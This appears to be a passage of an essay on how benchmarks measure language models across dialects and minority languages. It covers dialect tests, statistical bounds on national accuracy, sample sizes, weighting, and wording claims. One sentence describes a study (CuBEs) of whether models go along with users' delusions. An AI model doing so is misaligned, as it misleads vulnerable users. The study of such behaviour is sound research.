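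GPT-4o, the strongest of the ten models, lost only about one point on average. It dates from 2024, so current frontier models may lose even less. Some of the losses may also come from faulty rewrites, since reviewers judged that 6.5% failed to preserve the meaning and another 21% preserved it only partly. Tran and colleagues also chose items rich in words that vary by region, so ordinary messages might lead to smaller losses.

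Part of the difficulty may lie in how models split text into pieces. The pieces come from a fixed list, which developers build from strings that are common in the training text. A common word takes one or two pieces, but an unfamiliar dialect spelling may break into many fragments that carry little meaning. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that this also raises the price of a question, because many providers charge by the piece.

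Most dialects are mainly spoken, and gaps may be much larger in speech than in text. Platzgummer and colleagues describe work by Ducceschi and Franzini, who adapted OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to South Tyrolean recordings and reduced its error rate from 56% of words to 12%. The original model would have been almost useless to these speakers, even if a chatbot could read their text messages well, but fairly modest extra training removed most of the errors.

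### Words from Mainz and sayings from Saudi Arabia

Models do far worse when they have to explain dialect words on their own. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the Mainz dialect. They collected 2,351 words with definitions in Standard German and tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 1,851 of them.

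| Task | Best model, Mainz dialect | Average, Mainz dialect | Average, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a word | 6.3% | 4.2% | 86.9% |
| Produce the word from its definition | 1.5% | 0.6% | 58.8% |

Giving the best model 50 similar dictionary entries as examples raised its score for definitions to only 9.2%. The models don't know this vocabulary. A dictionary test is harsh, however, because it presents words without context, while a reader would normally meet *Rachebutzer* (sour wine) in a sentence about drinking. The second task also required one exact spelling, although the dialect has no settled spelling and its name can be written *Meenzerisch* or *Määnzerisch*.

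Bui and colleagues report no human scores. The dialect is dying out and has been losing words for decades, so many residents of Mainz might not recognise some entries from 1966 either. Comparing models with older and younger residents would show whether the models lack current local vocabulary or mainly words that have fallen out of use. Tests of words from other regions, such as CARTE's regional French subset, raise the same question.

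*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on 31 questions in Saudi dialect. Most were about sayings and words whose literal meaning is misleading. "May God whiten your face", for example, is a way of saying thank you. A few concerned customs and objects, such as traditional sandals.

Native speakers broke each correct answer down into points and deducted marks for mistakes:

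score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum points

Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. These scores are not percentages of correct answers and can fall below zero. On the question about sandals, Kimi K3 scored 62% and GPT-5.6 scored −45%. Scores varied so much between questions that GPT-5.6's average has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the ranking of the top three means little.

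The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They tried each question on a model first and revised or dropped it if the model answered perfectly. More than a third of the recorded errors were for "ambiguous framing", which includes replying in the wrong register, so a model could lose marks for explaining a saying correctly in formal Arabic. This category depends most on the scorers' judgement, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, who all work for the company Perle, have not yet measured how well scorers agree.

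The test also had no versions in Modern Standard Arabic, so a model's failure on the question about sandals could reflect either a lack of knowledge about them or trouble with the dialect. The Saudi results are good evidence that frontier models still fail on some local sayings, but they do not measure a gap in performance between dialect and Modern Standard Arabic.

### Arab customs in standard and dialect

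*ArabCulture-Dialogue*, a dataset by Al Kautsar and colleagues, does allow that comparison. It contains 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic and a dialect of the country. A model chooses the culturally appropriate reply from three options. The table shows results for the two commercial models and the five best smaller models, which have seven to nine billion parameters.

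| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | −0.3 |
| SILMA 9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | −6.7 |
| Hala 9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | −4.6 |
| Jais 2 8B | 74.0% | 71.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% | −6.2 |
| Jais 7B | 55.4% | 49.8% | −5.6 |

GPT-5 shows no gap between the two varieties. It scored slightly higher in dialect (92.4% against 90.8%) on the 1,390 conversations about customs specific to one country, so easy questions about customs shared across the region do not explain the result. The smaller models scored zero to seven points lower in dialect, and those with the smallest drops were barely better than guessing in either variety.

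These results show that a strong model can apply what it knows about customs when a conversation is in a national dialect, but not whether it can do so in every dialect of a country. Two people prepared each country's conversations, so the Egyptian ones are in whatever Egyptian Arabic those two use. If both write as people do in Cairo, the test doesn't measure how well a model handles Sa'idi. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that speakers within each country differ.

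The dialect versions may also be easier to follow than everyday speech. A language model drafted the conversations in Modern Standard Arabic, and the annotators revised them before translating them into dialect. Some translations still follow the wording of the standard text. With only three options, a model may also be able to pick the right one by recognizing a few words. GPT-5's 94.8% is therefore compatible with the small models' losses on Sa'idi. How well a frontier model handles customs in Sa'idi remains unknown, and the Sa'idi study does not show it, because it tested only small models and its questions were not about customs.

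### Choosing points on the chain

Adding one row called "dialect" would repeat the problem on a smaller scale. For Vietnamese, the average loss under that same label would be 1.8 points if the team recruited in the south and 6.2 if it recruited around Hue.

A better design would sample places instead of named dialects. A team could use an existing dialect atlas to choose towns at regular intervals, adding a town on either side of any known abrupt change in dialect. Local people would then rewrite the same questions in each town, and the results would list the town, the writers' backgrounds and the drop in the model's score compared with the standard version. Platzgummer and colleagues want developers to report a "dialect gap" for their models, and this figure would be much more informative with a list of towns.

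Testing a sample of places along a continuum is practical because neighbouring places tend to speak alike, so a result for one town is some evidence about the villages around it. If a chain is 1,000 kilometres long and only its two ends are tested, a village can be up to 500 kilometres from the nearest tested place. Testing six evenly spaced towns, including the ends, reduces that maximum to 100 kilometres. The Vietnamese results suggest that even six points can reveal a pattern that two would miss.

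The number of questions per town depends on how small a gap the team wants to detect. Suppose that one answer in ten changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a question moves from standard to dialect. If the true gap is small, the margin of error for n questions is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.1 ÷ n)

With 400 questions, as in the Vietnamese study, the margin is about three points, so GPT-4o's losses of up to two points could be due to chance. Narrowing the margin to two points requires about 960 questions per town, or 5,760 rewrites for six towns. If a six-point margin is enough, each town needs about 107 questions.

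Al Kautsar and colleagues spent about $10,000 to cover 13 countries with 26 annotators, or roughly $770 per dialect. Covering five places in each country at the same rate would take 130 annotators and about $50,000. The standard versions already exist, which would save money, but finding qualified writers outside the big cities could cost more. Platzgummer and colleagues put the cost of MMLU-ProX, an exam-style test in 29 languages, at nearly $80,000, so the cost of covering five places per country is within the range research teams already spend.

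Dialectologists sample far more densely than benchmark developers do. *An Aggregate Analysis of Pronunciation in the Goeman-Taeldeman-Van Reenen-Project Data* (Wieling, Heeringa and Nerbonne, 2007) uses transcriptions of 1,876 items for 613 places in the Netherlands and Belgium, which fieldworkers gathered over 15 years. No benchmark needs that much detail, but a team can use such data to choose the few towns it will sample.

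Wieling and colleagues also noticed that the Belgian transcriptions differed substantially from the Dutch ones. Differences between the people who record a dialect can look like differences between dialects, and the same could happen if one writer in a town changes every word and another changes only a few. Having at least two writers per town follow the same instructions would make this easier to detect. The writers should also differ in age, because grandparents and grandchildren in places like Mainz may no longer speak the same dialect.

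## What can be concluded from one language per country?

Few teams will sample towns along a dialect continuum soon, so most results tables will keep giving each country one score in one language. These scores are good evidence of which model did better on those questions. All the models face the same questions and answer key, so a badly worded question or a key that reflects only city graduates' answers affects every model. Much of that effect disappears when a reader compares the models.

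*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models score 80% and 75% on 500 questions each. If they answered different questions, the margin of error on the 5-point gap would be 5.2 points, so chance could explain it. If they answered the same questions and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 3.7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

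A fixed set of questions is also useful for tracking progress. If a newer model scores 60% where its predecessor scored 40%, it handles those questions better. *Global PIQA* describes this as one of its main uses for languages with little digital text. The comparison fails once the answers leak into training data, which probably explains why one competition team scored 99.2% in Assamese. Keeping some questions unpublished would make such leaks easier to detect.

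A low score also shows that a model fails people like those who wrote the answer key. If a model misses most Turkish customs when people ask for help in Turkish, it does not serve everyone in Türkiye well. A high score would not show that a model serves everyone there well, because it reflects only one group.

Comparisons between countries are weaker because the questions usually differ. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries for *INCLUDE-2.0*. They ask users not to rank languages or countries by these scores, because the exams, subjects and levels of difficulty vary between them.

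### The range for a whole country

Suppose that a benchmark tests a group that makes up a share *p* of a country's people, and that a model answers a fraction *a* of this group's questions correctly. Let *b* be the fraction it would answer correctly for everyone else, with each person asking in their own language about their own customs. Then:

national accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The benchmark measures *a* but not *b*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. National accuracy must therefore lie between these limits:

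p × a ≤ national accuracy ≤ p × a + (1 − p)

The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of people nobody tested. The table shows its limits for a score of 80%.

| Share of the population tested | Lowest possible national accuracy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | 95% |
| 44% | 35% | 91% |
| 70% | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

About 44% of Indians count as Hindi speakers in the census, and about 26% name Hindi itself as their mother tongue. A model that scores 80% in Hindi could therefore have a national accuracy as low as 35%, or 21% using the narrower count. These figures assume that the test represents all Hindi speakers. If it represents only graduates in large cities, the tested share of the population is smaller and the range of possible national accuracy is wider.

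The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people's answers are missing. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a larger survey does not narrow these bounds, because it also has more missing answers. Similarly, ten times as many questions in Hindi would give a more precise score for Hindi speakers but no information about anyone else.

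The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran used them for surveys in the 1950s and then abandoned them for this reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Manski answers that researchers should accept a wide range if that is all the data can support. Any narrower range requires assumptions, and stronger assumptions are less credible. The objection is partly valid for benchmarks, since a current model is very unlikely to get everything wrong for the other 56% of Indians. Some assumptions are reasonable, but readers need to know what they are.

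### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. The table shows this for a model that scores 80% on a group making up 44% of the population.

| Assumption about the people not tested | Range for national accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35–91% |
| The model at least matches random guessing among four options | 49–91% |
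| It does no better for them than for the tested group | 35–80% |
| It does no better for them, and at most 20 points worse | 69–80% |
| It does equally well for them | 80% |

The guessing assumption is fairly safe for multiple-choice tests, but it does not apply when people ask questions in their own words. It also raises the lower limit without making the model more useful, because random answers help nobody.

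The assumption that untested people fare no better, like those in Manski and Pepper's *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Manski and Pepper have used such assumptions to bound the effect of schooling on wages. The direction is usually plausible for a country's smaller languages, because models have less text to learn from. But the best scores on *Global PIQA*'s translated questions were slightly higher in Basque, Catalan and Galician than in Spanish. Results on customs are even less predictable, since GPT-4 did better on Bali than on East Java, which has far more people.

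Any claim that scores differ by at most 20 points between a country's languages needs evidence from that country. The claim would have been badly wrong in Nigeria, where the best scores on the same questions were 99% in Hausa and 33% in Ekpeye.

Treating the Hindi score as India's score assumes that the model does equally well for everyone, which is the last assumption in the table. This is a version of what statisticians call "missing at random", which Manski considers rarely credible outside a perfectly run randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful here because benchmark teams tend to leave out groups with little digital text and few online workers, and a lack of text also tends to lower a model's accuracy.

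A small amount of data from the untested group would help more than most of these assumptions. Suppose a team tests the model on 100 questions that represent a random sample of the other 56%, and it answers 60 correctly. The estimate of national accuracy becomes 0.44 × 80% + 0.56 × 60%, or about 69%. Sampling error in the new questions adds about five points of uncertainty either way, so the range narrows from 56 points to about 11. However, it is difficult to find a sample that represents so many different communities.

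### When the ranking reverses

A benchmark in the majority's language can also favour the wrong model. Suppose that the majority makes up 70% of a country. Model A answers 90% of the majority's questions correctly and 40% of everyone else's, while model B answers 80% and 75%:

- model A: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%
- model B: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 75% = 78.5%

A test of the majority alone would rank A ten points above B, although B is better for the country as a whole. The ranking reverses only if B's lead among the untested people exceeds A's lead among the tested people multiplied by p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the tested share of the population. Here the threshold is 10 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 points, and B leads by 35. If the majority made up 90% of the population, B would need a lead of more than 90 points, so a reversal would be almost impossible. If the tested group made up 44%, a lead of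 eight points would be enough.

Romanou and colleagues looked for such reversals across languages. They gave more than 20 models four-option questions from school, professional and licensing exams. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. In Kannada, for example, GPT-5.5 won by 78.4% to 78.2%. Only eight of the 36 differences were statistically significant. In most languages, the full ranking of models was also close to the overall ranking, with a median correlation of 0.95.

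The exceptions include several minority languages. The table compares the best model in each language with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Country | Language | Best model | Its score | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Gujarati | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| India | Telugu | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| India | Maithili | Gemma 3 12B | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| Nigeria | Idoma | GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 42.7% |
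| Nigeria | Jju | Mistral 7B | 34.4% | 29.6% |
| Nigeria | Tangale | Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| Ethiopia | Oromo | Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% | 23.3% |

A team that chose Gemini for its results in Telugu or Gujarati might therefore have chosen badly for Maithili. But the Maithili test has only 245 questions, and the top score among more than 20 models probably owes something to luck. In Tangale and Oromo, Gemini scored about as well as guessing would, so the rankings there may be due to chance. Mistral 7B's score of about one third in Tangale is not a good reason to choose it for Tangale speakers.

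Some low scores may come from faulty questions. The best score in Galician was only 31.7%, although a model reached 99% in that language on *Global PIQA*. The exams mostly cover school and professional subjects, so they give only indirect evidence about customs. For these subjects, scores in a country's main language are usually enough to find a good model for speakers of a minority language, but small differences between those scores should not decide which model they get.

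Rankings may be less stable when the test measures opinions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five models on ideological scales, and 40–50% of the pairwise rankings reversed between English and another language. Some of those models scored so close together that chance could have reversed their order.

Adding scores in other languages cannot fully replace testing in the missing one. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models' answers, makes this point mathematically. A model may be unusually good or bad in a particular language, and researchers cannot estimate that deviation without scores in that language.

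### How many questions a regional claim needs

Reporting a separate score for each region or minority requires enough questions about each. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

With 20 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) = 0.089, or about nine percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is almost twice as large, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

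Even that range may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual method tends to understate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the method gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model's accuracy is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

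Comparing two groups takes many more questions. If each group has its own questions, a version of Miller's formula gives the number needed per group:

questions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a₁ × (1 − a₁) + a₂ × (1 − a₂)) ÷ gap²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the model's true accuracies for the two groups. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap between accuracies of 85% and 75% takes about 250 questions per group, and detecting one between 80% and 70% takes about 290. The table shows the smallest gap a test would reliably detect if the model's accuracy for the better-served group is 80%.

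| Questions per group | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 290 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

No country in CulturalBench has more than 59 questions, so two countries would have to differ by about 23 points for a comparison to detect the difference. Covering India's 28 states with 290 questions each would take 8,120 questions. If a team compared all 378 pairs of states with a 5% rate of false alarms, about 19 pairs would look significantly different even if the model served every state equally well. The team would need a stricter threshold or a short list of comparisons chosen in advance.

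Using the same questions for both groups reduces the number of questions needed. If a team translates one set into two dialects and the model's results on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, about 150 questions are enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%. This works for measuring the effect of language, but questions about local customs often have to differ between places.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions by one writer may share a topic, style or level of difficulty, so each new one adds less information. Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using maths problems that came from templates. Scores typically varied by 2.7 points between samples when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

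The loss depends on how alike the questions from one source are, which the intraclass correlation ρ measures:

number of independent questions they are worth = number of questions ÷ (1 + (questions per source − 1) × ρ)

In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for the maths templates and typically 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. If questions by the same writer were as correlated as tasks from the same project, 290 questions by two local writers would give about as much information as 49 independent ones. The same number from 29 writers, with ten questions each, would give about as much as 222. The correlation for writers may be higher or lower, but a region with two question writers needs to add writers before adding questions.

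### Whose average?

Once a team has scores for several groups, it still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a country has three language communities, with 70%, 25% and 5% of the population, and a ministry is choosing among three models.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest community (70%) | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Middle community (25%) | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Smallest community (5%) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
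| Average person | 85.5% | 83.3% | 70% |
| Average community | 65% | 73.3% | 70% |
| Worst-served community | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Each model scores best on one of the three summaries. The average across people is the right summary for estimating how many of a population's questions a model will answer correctly. A language institute that wants to know how well technology supports the country's languages has reason to count each community equally. For an emergency line or a benefits office, the worst-served group matters most, because its members can't go elsewhere.

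Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, connect the two averages with a single exponent, τ:

weight of a language = speakersᵗ ÷ sum of speakersᵗ over all languages, where t = τ

Setting τ = 1 counts each person equally, and setting τ = 0 counts each language equally. At τ = 0.5, model D overtakes model C, by 80% to 78%. Blasi and colleagues found that the choice of τ also changes which languages appear to need the most work. Counting people equally puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top. A balance between the two gives more priority to languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, and counting languages equally gives more priority to small ones such as North Sámi and Warlpiri.

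*Average Is Not Enough* (2023) links these choices to ethics. Averaging performance resembles utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's benefits, while looking at the minimum resembles prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. The two can conflict in practice. In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* (2022), the older model XLM-R had the best average performance but larger gaps between groups of speakers and between languages.

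*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a case study of Indian languages, directly measures inequality in performance across languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient is zero when a system performs equally well in every language. A model that scores 30% in every language would therefore have a coefficient of zero, so the coefficient is useful only alongside the scores.

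*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a fair model should perform as well in each language as the available resources realistically allow. This is a sensible way to judge developers, who cannot train on text that does not exist. But a model could be fair in this sense and still be useless to a speaker of Ekpeye.

The worst-served group's score also tends to be too low because of chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups, and each group has 20 questions. The lowest of the ten scores would still average about 66%. A team that wants to report the minimum should therefore test the lowest-scoring group again with new questions.

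### Do low scores generalise better than high ones?

A low score might be a better guide to the whole country than a high one, because the main language usually has the most text and a model that fails in it seems unlikely to succeed in smaller ones. The bounds alone do not support this idea. If the tested group makes up 44% of the population, a score of 20% means the score for the whole country could be anywhere from 9% to 65%, a range as wide as the one for a score of 80%.

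Low scores generalise better than high ones only if the model does no better for untested people than for tested ones. The range is then a × (1 − p) wide, which makes it narrower for the low score (9% to 20%) than for the high one (35% to 80%).

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's score in one language predicts its scores in a country's other languages. High scores carried over from Spanish to Basque but not from Hausa to Ekpeye. In Ghana, the best scores in Romanou and colleagues' exams were 45% in Ewe, 46% in Ga and Dangme, and 56% in Dagbani, so a low score in one of these languages would have been a fair guide to the others. Elsewhere, a low score in one language was a poor guide to scores in another. GPT-5.1 did far better in Uyghur than in Mongolian, and GPT-4.1 did far better on Irish customs in English than in Irish.

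*Global PIQA* allows a related test of whether scores on one set of questions carry over to another set in the same language. It has both translated and locally written questions for 126 varieties. In 122 of them, the best model reached at least 80% on the translated questions, and in all but two of these, the best score on the local questions was also at least 80%. The exceptions were Lingala, which fell from 92% to 72%, and Plateau Malagasy, which fell from 95% to 76%. Of the four varieties below 80% on the translated questions, Ekpeye and Idoma stayed below it on the local ones, but Isoko and Urhobo rose above it. High scores carried over more reliably than low ones here, but there were only four low scores, and the local questions had only two options, which made 80% easier to reach.

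A low score in one language is more likely to apply to a country's other languages when the model lacks the knowledge than when it has trouble with the language tested. To find missing knowledge, Romanou and colleagues counted the questions on which the models as a group did no better than guessing in either the original language or English. These made up 34% of the questions about regional facts in Ghana and 30% in Nigeria, compared with 14% overall. Such failures would probably affect speakers of many languages. But on about half of these questions in each country, the models did significantly worse than guessing, which suggests that some of the questions have misleading options or a wrong answer key.

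A low score on deliberately difficult questions, such as CulturALL's, may not predict how well a model answers ordinary questions, even from the people the benchmark covers.

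## How should benchmark authors word their claims?

Many readers see only a benchmark's title, abstract or results table and never reach the limitations section. Authors tend to describe the same test more broadly at the start of a paper than at the end, as in *Global PIQA* and the test of French regional knowledge by Almeida Carneiro and colleagues.

Two other recent benchmarks do the same. *CrossCult-KIBench* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adding cultural knowledge to models that interpret pictures. For a picture of a man and a woman shaking hands, for example, the expected answer can differ between English, Chinese and Arabic. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studies whether behaviours such as political bias, or going along with a user's delusions, change with the user's country.

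| Benchmark | Wording in the title, abstract or stated aim | Wording in the limitations or ethics section |
|---|---|---|
| *Global PIQA* | "100+ Languages and Cultures" | The examples are "snapshots specific to our authors and researchers" |
| Zeng and colleagues | "English, Chinese, and Arabic language-culture groups" | A language does not define a culture, and its speakers need not share norms |
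| Ayad and colleagues | "12 distinct cultures" | Country is a proxy, and one baseline per country "risks flattening localized nuances" |
| Almeida Carneiro and colleagues | "genuine alignment with French socio-cultural and geographic contexts" | Scores do not measure "real-world regional competence or cultural sensitivity" |

The right-hand column is accurate in every case, so these teams are not hiding anything. But someone who reads only the middle column will overestimate what the tests cover.

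The "12 distinct cultures" in Ayad and colleagues' English-language study are 12 countries, including India, Nigeria, Germany and the United States. Five crowdworkers per country read short conversations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged whether the AI in them had behaved badly. The paper reports that Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than the other countries.

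Panels of five can disagree by chance even when their countries do not. Suppose that in each of two countries, 40% of people would object to a conversation and 60% would not. The chance that at least three of five people object is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317

The two panels would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time (2 × 0.317 × 0.683). The study used about three conversations for each question, which makes opposite verdicts less likely, but the same five people judged all of them. "Sixty English-speaking crowdworkers in 12 countries" would describe the evidence better than "12 distinct cultures".

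*CrossCult-KIBench* reports 9,800 cases in its abstract. This total can suggest broader cultural coverage than the benchmark has, because the cases are 200 variations on each of 49 situations. The published comparison of methods uses only ten of those situations. The Arabic questions stand for the whole "Arab region", which has about twenty countries.

CARTE's title refers to knowledge "Across France", but the benchmark leaves out the five overseas regions, where more than two million people live. The two volunteers who checked its questions could look them up online, so their approval does not show that people in Brittany or Corsica would know the answers.

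Choi and colleagues handle one caveat better in XL-SafetyBench. They report that cultural awareness fell below 40% in India and Türkiye, and add in the same sentence that their design cannot separate the effect of language from that of country, so anyone who copies the sentence also copies the caveat. They also call their rows "country-language pairs", which is more exact than "cultures". But their warnings about dialects and highly educated annotators come later, in the limitations section.

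### How laboratories report multilingual scores

Companies that release models usually publish a model card or system card, a document describing the model's tests and known limits. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) has one row labelled "Multilingual Q&A", where the model scores 92.6%. The score comes from MMMLU, a set of exam-style questions that translators converted from English into 14 languages. The table does not name the languages or give a margin of error, although the card links to a separate page on methods.

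An average this high can include a very poor result in one language. If a model averaged 92.6% across 14 languages and scored 95% in 13 of them, its score in the last one would be about 61% (14 × 92.6 − 13 × 95). Nothing suggests that Gemini's scores are distributed this way, but the table would look the same if they were.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page similarly gives 85.2% for the company's largest open model, Gemma 4 31B. On the translated questions in *Global PIQA*, the same model averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. The figures come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other, but a developer in Lagos or Kampala would learn much more from the regional averages.

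Google DeepMind is right not to describe the MMMLU score as cultural, because a translated question about physics or American law does little to test a model's knowledge of local customs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the sentence "Output quality varies by language" on page 10. This is true, but it names no languages, so it does not help a Yoruba speaker decide whether to rely on the model. The section on multilingual performance, which begins on page 186, reports three tests separately, including MILU, which covers Indian languages, and INCLUDE, which uses local exams. Separate results are more useful than one average, and the warning on page 10 could name the languages in which the model did worst.

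### What a claim needs to name

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every dataset come with a description of its language variety, the people who wrote or spoke the text, the situation in which they did so, and the people who annotated it. They suggested a long version for the dataset's own documentation and a 60-to-100-word summary for any paper that uses the dataset.

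A data statement describes the material but leaves readers to work out which conclusions it supports. To address that problem in psychology, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality* that every empirical paper identify and justify its target population, the people to whom the result is meant to apply. Authors would also state which features of the materials, procedure and historical period they expect the result to depend on.

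Statements about who a benchmark's results apply to can easily become formulaic. "Our results may not apply to all Indians" is true of almost any test, so readers learn nothing from it. A more useful version for a Hindi benchmark might be: "We expect similar scores if other Hindi-speaking graduates write the answer key. We have no evidence about people who would ask in Bhojpuri or Tamil." Another team could test that expectation and find it wrong.

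A claim also depends on construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A cultural benchmark has poor construct validity if, for example, a model can pass by picking the answer most associated with a country's name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical methods when comparing models.

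After reviewing more than 50 papers, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) applies similar ideas to culture in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*. The paper recommends that benchmark authors report, at a minimum, whether they translated the questions or had local people write them, which language varieties they included, whether the questions concern dominant or minority groups, and how local people checked the questions. It also recommends that they limit claims about cultural competence to the settings they tested, and make narrower claims when a benchmark is poorly documented. These are one researcher's recommendations, and the paper does not test whether better reporting changes how people use scores.

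Together, these proposals suggest that a claim about a cultural score should include seven things. The table applies them to the Hindi part of XL-SafetyBench.

| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| Language variety and script | Hindi in Devanagari script, without systematic coverage of dialects |
| Place | India |
| Who wrote and checked the questions | Language models drafted them, and two native speakers with degrees and at least 15 years in India chose among them |
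| Year | 2026 |
| Kind of knowledge | Noticing, without a prompt, that a request would breach a custom or law |
| Number of questions and uncertainty | 100 requests about 20 customs and laws; a score of 63% has a margin of 9 to 21 points |
| Groups not tested | Indians who would ask in another language |

The margin is a range because each custom or law appears in five requests. If the five results are independent, the test has 100 pieces of evidence and the margin is about nine points. If a model always passes or fails all five together, there are only 20 and the margin is about 21 points. Choi and colleagues consider 100 scenarios per country enough for comparing countries. They are enough for large gaps, such as the one between the United States and Türkiye, but not for a gap of five points.

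The kind of knowledge tested can matter more than anything else a claim specifies. The best score in Hindi was 97% on *Global PIQA*'s locally written questions but 63% on XL-SafetyBench, although both comparisons included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models choose between two options in *Global PIQA*, which is much easier than noticing a taboo in the middle of another task, as XL-SafetyBench requires. If both papers had described what they tested as "cultural understanding of India", the results would seem to contradict each other.

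The year matters because models, customs and laws all change. Bagheri Nezhad recommends publishing benchmarks in numbered versions and having communities recheck them, since otherwise an old answer key still reflects the customs of the year it was written.

A team can't list every group its benchmark leaves out, but it can name the largest ones. Bagheri Nezhad argues that an analysis of missing groups belongs in the main evaluation, not an appendix, and cites a survey of 105 benchmarks that found they concentrate heavily on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. A team with a Hindi test could add that about 56% of Indians are not counted as Hindi speakers in the census.

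### Four sentences rewritten

A high score often leads to a sentence such as "The model understands Indian culture." The evidence from *Global PIQA* supports something narrower:

> In a 2026 comparison, the best model correctly answered 97 of 100 Hindi questions about everyday life and customs (95% interval: 92–99%). Each question had two options, and native speakers checked them. The score does not cover people who use India's other languages.

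Benchmark authors should avoid saying that a model "understands" a custom, because it can pick the right option without understanding the custom. They should also state the number of options so that readers can allow for guessing.

Low scores produce overbroad claims too. Llama 4 Maverick scored 4% on the Hindi part of XL-SafetyBench, which someone might report as "Llama 4 Maverick knows almost nothing about Indian customs." A better version would be:

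> When users made 100 requests in Hindi that would breach an Indian custom or law, Llama 4 Maverick showed awareness of the problem in 4% of its relevant replies. The test does not show whether the model would recognise these customs and laws if asked about them directly or in English.

On average, models recognised far more of these customs and laws when asked about them directly, so failure to mention one is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of it. The rewritten sentence is still a serious criticism, because a user who needed a warning would rarely have received one, whatever the reason.

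Comparisons of two countries tempt authors to name a cause. "Models know American culture better than Turkish culture" attributes the whole gap to knowledge, but the scores also depend on the language and on the requests themselves:

On average, ten models showed awareness of a local custom or law in 69.5% of replies to English requests about the United States and 38.5% of replies to Turkish requests about Türkiye. The two sets of requests differed, and the test cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the language.

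For some purposes, the cause does not matter. A company that plans to offer a chatbot in Turkish can use the 38.5% figure because its customers will ask about Turkey in Turkish.

A ranking of models is usually safer, but "Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most culturally aware model" still goes too far. It could become:

> Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76.1%, the highest of ten models tested in early 2026, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered ten countries in one language each. Gemini led or shared the lead in eight countries, but its overall lead may be due to chance.

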